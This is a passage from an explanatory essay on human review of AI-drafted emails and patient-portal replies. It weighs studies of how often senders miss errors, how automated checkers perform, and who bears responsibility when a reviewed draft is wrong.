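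A more accurate AI can even lead to more wrong emails being sent. Suppose again that opening the thread takes half a minute. At a 5% error rate, checking still saves more time than it takes, and 1.7% of emails go out wrong. At 4%, checking takes slightly more time than it saves, so a sensible reviewer stops and 4% go out wrong. The total time lost to checking and errors still falls, from about 2.7 minutes per email to 2.4, because the reviewer saves more time than the extra errors take up. Whether that is progress depends on who loses the time, since the employee saves it but the customer may have to deal with the errors.

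The best real-world evidence comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. So AI can improve overall results even though radiologists sometimes follow its mistakes. But the trial measured a whole screening programme with trained readers, and an employee working alone to review email has no comparable system.

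A reviewer who relies on an assistant's average error rate can also miss the emails that most need checking. Suppose the assistant makes errors in 0.5% of routine replies and 10% of emails about contract terms, and contract emails make up a tenth of the total. The average is 1.45%, which is below the 1.7% threshold, so a reviewer who goes by the average checks nothing and sends errors in 10% of the contract emails. A reviewer who knows which kind of email the assistant gets wrong can spend 1.76 minutes on each contract email and send the rest unchecked. Errors then remain in 1.7% of the contract emails, and checking takes about 11 seconds per email when averaged over all emails.

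## What draft review protects against in outgoing email

Having a person decide whether to send each draft prevents some unwanted email, even if that person doesn't read the drafts. Mandal and colleagues report in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) that an AI tool at a New York health system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that staff left unanswered. If the tool had sent its drafts automatically, all of those unanswered messages would have received an AI reply.

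A sender who reads the draft can also catch a wrong recipient, a wrong claim, or an unwanted disclosure or commitment before the email goes out. But the screen shows only some of the information needed to catch these mistakes.

| Mistake | What the screen shows | What else the sender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | The name or address | Knowledge of who should get the email |
| Wrong claim, such as "15 May" | The claim | The date agreed in the thread |
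| Disclosure | The text, but not hidden data in an attachment | Knowledge of what the recipient may see |
| Unwanted commitment, such as "We guarantee" | The wording | The thread, and the limits of the sender's authority |

People often miss a wrong address even though it is in plain view. Misdirected emails made up 21% of the incidents reported to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other type, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). They were also the most common type among 61 breaches reported in Guernsey in late 2025, according to ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*. Neither source gives a rate per email, because regulators don't know how many emails went to the right person. A person presumably pressed "send" on most of these emails, so having to press it doesn't reliably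 stop even a visible mistake.

An employee could read every visible word of an email and its attachment and still send a customer another customer's prices in a hidden row. The ICO recommends software that detects hidden metadata, filters and concealed rows in documents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

AI drafts may contain more unwanted commitments than people would write themselves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, sorted the content of replies to patients into eight themes. One of them, care coordination, includes promises such as "We'll reach out after we receive the results." It appeared in 78% of drafts from three small AI models given no special instructions, compared with 45% of clinicians' own replies. These figures also count care coordination content other than promises.

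Email apps can also make it harder to check a claim. *Content-Driven Local Response* describes how the mobile versions of Gmail, Outlook and Superhuman hid the incoming email by showing the AI draft in a pop-up over an empty page. A sender could see "15 May" in the draft but would have to remember the agreed date or go back to look for it.

### How often people send drafts unedited

*Content-Driven Local Response* reports a pilot in which 17 people answered simulated emails on their phones for five days. Participants composed 30% of the replies entirely from AI suggestions, which they picked sentence by sentence and didn't edit. In the main experiment, 126 people also got drafts of whole messages, and they sent 77.8% of these unedited.

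People can check a draft without editing it. Participants rejected 28% of the first whole-message drafts and asked for another. The drafts they left unedited may also have been sound. Of the 378 replies participants wrote with whole-message drafts, about 310 covered the key points of the briefing, and participants had edited only about 84. Even if all the edited replies covered the key points, at least 226 of the 294 unedited replies (77%) did too.

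The results were much worse when people told the AI nothing about what they wanted to say. Of 83 replies that the AI generated from the incoming email alone, 49% were sent without a key point. The researchers had given the briefings only to the participants, so the participants had to add any details the AI didn't have, such as someone being unavailable on a certain date.

Clinicians use AI drafts far less readily. The 75 staff in the New York study chose "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always needed to edit them before sending. Neither the experiment nor the clinics show how office workers treat drafts to real customers, but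 the difference between the two suggests that an experiment with nothing at stake can overstate how often people send drafts unedited.

New York staff took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they started with a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch. If each draft they used saved 24 seconds, spending about six seconds reading each unused draft would cancel the saving. This estimate is rough because the times are medians and staff chose which drafts to use.

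Studies at two other American health systems found no reduction in reply time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports that, among 122 physicians in San Diego, those with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies. In a five-week pilot at Stanford, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) found no change in reading or writing time, although staff reported a lighter workload and less emotional exhaustion (*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*).

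### Choosing drafts as a filter

Clinicians who discard a draft also discard its errors, whether or not they noticed them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured this with an automated checker, using 1,570 patient messages from Stanford's health system. Clinicians had used 132 of the AI drafts and discarded the other 1,438.

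The checker was itself an AI model. It received the patient's message, the draft, data from the patient's record, and up to five similar earlier messages with clinicians' replies. It first checked the draft for errors, then classified any it found using a list of 59 types.

It counted 36 errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the discarded ones (0.69 per draft). A random sample of 132 drafts would contain about 86 errors on average, more than twice as many as the 132 that clinicians used. But clinicians may not have noticed the errors they avoided. They may have used drafts mainly for simple questions, which the AI is more likely to answer correctly, or rejected long drafts that also happened to contain more errors.

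The drop from 0.69 to 0.27 doesn't mean that clinicians detect about 61% of errors. A clinician may discard a faulty draft because it is too long, without noticing the error. A clinician may also correct a faulty draft and use it, and the researchers wouldn't have recorded the correction because they counted errors in the draft rather than in the reply the patient received.

The checker's counts are also unreliable. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and assigned 102 specific error labels. The checker found 59 of these (58%) and added 75 that the physician hadn't assigned, so more than half of its labels were wrong by the physician's standard. It probably finds less than 58% of errors in ordinary use, because the sample gives too little weight to errors in drafts the checker didn't flag. The researchers picked half of the 100 drafts because automated checking had flagged them, but the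 checker flagged only 20% of the full set.

The types of error are more informative than the totals. Incomplete answers, data from the wrong patient, wrong names in the greeting and a lack of empathy were rarer in used drafts. Failure to refer an urgent problem was 1.1 percentage points more common, and missing advice on when to seek further help was 0.4 points more common. With only 132 used drafts, these increases represent one or two drafts and could easily be due to chance, but they fit Biro's experiment, in which most physicians sent replies without an urgent warning.

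### What editing costs

A sender may discard a draft that needs a lot of editing, or settle for it as it is. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They measured how much of each draft matched the clinician's reply and how much of that reply the draft contained.

For the best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions based on the eight themes, these shares were 20% and 43%. The clinician would therefore delete 80% of the draft and add 57% of their own reply. To get a single score, the researchers used the harmonic mean:

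2 × 0.20 × 0.43 / (0.20 + 0.43) ≈ 0.27

They report 0.26, presumably because they averaged over messages, and interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing.

A clinician's reply used as a draft for another clinician scored only 24%. Few clinicians would rewrite three-quarters of a colleague's good reply, so the measure counts many differences of taste as necessary edits. It also treats deleting a sentence as equal work to writing one. The 26% is therefore a poor guide to the time a draft would save, and an even worse guide to how many errors a reviewer would find.

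Dartmouth's summary says that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than writing replies themselves, but the researchers didn't time anyone, and the hospital didn't allow them to use their models on live messages. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. His colleagues say that drafts already save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

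Some of the missing content was important. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she had constant nausea. The AI draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that someone reviewing the AI draft would have to think of unprompted. Without special instructions, only 2% of the three small models' drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

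### A thousand drafts

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts and 5% of them contain one error each. A sender who corrects a third of these errors, as Biro's physicians did, sends 33 faulty emails instead of 50. Review helps, but most of the errors still reach recipients.

Now suppose a program also checks every draft, catches 80% of the errors, and the sender fixes everything it flags. The number of faulty emails is

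1,000 × 0.05 × the share of errors that both the sender and the program miss

The program misses 10 of the 50 errors. Between zero and ten faulty emails then go out, depending on how many of those errors the sender catches. If the sender misses all ten, the sender's reading has added nothing. If the two miss errors independently, the sender catches a third of the ten and about seven go out. A program that catches only 58% of errors, the share that Chen's checker found in the physician's review, misses 21 of the 50.

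| Errors missed by the sender and the program | Faulty emails if the program catches 80% | Faulty emails if it catches 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap as little as possible | 0 | 4 |
| Are independent | 7 | 14 |
| Overlap as much as possible | 10 | 21 |

Chen's results suggest that people and programs miss partly different errors. The physician found more faults in clinical reasoning than the checker did, while the checker flagged twice as many drafts for poor communication. The checker also often missed breaches of a clinic's own procedures, which staff may know even if nobody has written them down. However, this physician was looking for errors, and a busy sender could easily miss the same ones as the program. Neither will catch an error if they both lack the necessary information, such as what a client said on the phone.

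False alarms could reduce the benefit. If the program also flags 5% of the 950 sound drafts, it produces about 48 false warnings and 40 correct ones. Suppose senders and the program miss errors independently, but senders get so used to false warnings that they ignore half of the correct warnings about errors they had missed. Then 20 faulty emails go out instead of seven.

Senders might also stop reading their drafts because they expect the program to find the errors. If they still act on every warning, ten faulty emails go out with the better program and 21 with the weaker one. Either program would then protect recipients better than a sender who corrects only a third of the errors and sends 33 faulty emails, but not better than a careful sender who corrects 90%.

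### Comparison with email written by hand

Nobody seems to have measured how often people get a date or a price wrong in ordinary emails they write themselves, so there is no way to tell whether 33 faulty emails in 1,000 is better or worse than the rate without AI. The phone experiment does allow a comparison on the same tasks.

| | Written by hand | Whole-message AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a key point | 13% | 18% |
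| Had no greeting | 8.5% | 0% |
| Language errors per 1,000 characters | 3.75 | 1.76 |
| Average length in characters | 303 | 536 |

The difference in missed key points nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for replies the AI generated without input from the sender (p = 0.86). People who told the AI what to say apparently missed about as many key points as people who wrote the email themselves.

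AI drafts had fewer than half as many language errors per character as handwritten emails, but they were much longer. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.1 errors per handwritten email and 0.9 per AI-assisted one, so the recipient would hardly notice a difference. These errors are mostly small slips in spelling, grammar and punctuation, and they don't show how often an email contains a wrong fact.

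### Ways to improve review

Automated comparison with other records has the most direct support. Chen and colleagues' checker found 58% of the physician's specific error labels when it had similar earlier messages and replies, but only 29% without them. The share of its own labels that were right also fell, from 44% to 23%. An email program could compare a draft with the thread and with earlier replies to the same customer. Dates and prices should be easier to compare than medical advice, though the program would also have to check the thread for details the draft leaves out, such as a cancellation right.

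Showing the source beside each claim should help people who wouldn't otherwise look it up, as the original text helped the student translators. But access to the source isn't enough, since Bedi's clinicians had it and still missed half of the omissions.

Reviewers also need to see the right source. In the phone experiment, the app that helped people sentence by sentence kept the incoming email in view, yet replies written with it missed key points most often. The missing facts were in the briefing, which participants had to open separately. Similarly, an employee replying to a customer may need to see the signed contract as well as the customer's latest email.

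Highlighting names, dates and promises would draw attention to details that are easy to check. It may add little for names, since clinicians already seem to avoid drafts with a wrong name in the greeting. Promises seem more worth highlighting because they can sound like ordinary politeness. But highlighting can't mark something that is missing. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, reminding clinicians of a theme instead of writing the text for them. Such a reminder could prompt a clinician to ask, for example, whether the patient might be pregnant.

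For high-stakes messages, a second reader can catch some of what the first one missed, as physicians did when they checked dictated notes after transcriptionists had reviewed them. In the 1,000-draft example, a second person who independently corrects a third of the remaining errors would reduce the faulty emails from 33 to 22. The gain will be smaller if both people skim the same way or each relies on the other. An employer would also have to pay for the second reading, so it makes more sense for contract terms than for routine replies.

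Delayed sending gives people time to stop a message after they press "send". It is most likely to help with mistakes that a sender suddenly recognises, such as a wrong recipient. It probably does little to prevent errors that people would find only by checking the thread.

An employer could also use the planted test errors from the bonus scheme described earlier to measure the correction rate, which none of these field studies provides. If employees correct only 30 of 100 planted errors, and those errors are about as hard to find as real ones, then draft review is a weak safeguard.

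### Who is responsible for a reviewed draft

Most of the debate about responsibility concerns medicine, where regulators rely heavily on the person who checks the text. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into written notes. Guidance written specifically for AI scribes treats the clinician's check as the main safeguard. For example, an Australian information sheet says clinicians must confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete".

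California applies similar reasoning to messages. A state law requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, and how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The exemption makes sense if review turns the draft into the clinician's own reply. But a physician can read a draft and still miss the signs of ketoacidosis, and the patient then gets an unsafe answer with no notice that AI wrote it.

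Critics argue that such rules assign blame without providing protection. Under what Atiku calls a "drafting fiction", AI text counts as provisional until a clinician approves it, but the guidance rarely specifies how long a proper review takes or what the clinician should compare the text with. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that relying on clinicians this way shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Johns Hopkins professor Christopher Myers warns of an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

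The experiments support the critics' doubts about how well review protects against errors, since people miss many of them even when they are trying to do their job. Atiku cites a test in which a health technology centre in south-west England found errors in the summaries of every AI scribe it tried. The programs' accuracy also varied as suppliers updated them, so a clinician who has learned where a program tends to fail may have to learn it again.

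Review keeps a person accountable, which is the reply to its critics. New Zealand's medical council says that a doctor's professional registration "cannot be transferred" to an AI system. A patient who gets bad advice can ask the doctor to explain and correct it, and a professional body can investigate the doctor. Similarly, a customer who rearranges a warehouse because a business email gave the wrong delivery date needs someone who can put it right. Atiku accepts that clinicians should keep checking notes, but wants employers to protect time for it and regulators to define what a reasonable check involves.

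The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the scholar Price, who would give reviewing clinicians training and clear, limited roles, with continued monitoring of the AI. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to assess whether medical AI can work safely without constant clinician oversight. This would shift some of the burden of proof from the clinician to the system.

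Accountability is a good reason to have a named sender, but it doesn't mean the sender should take all the blame. The supplier influences how often the assistant makes errors, and the employer decides how many drafts an employee has to handle and whether the thread is visible beside each draft. An employee who sends "15 May" is largely responsible if they had the thread open and plenty of time, but much less so if they had to clear 60 drafts by noon in an app that hid the thread.
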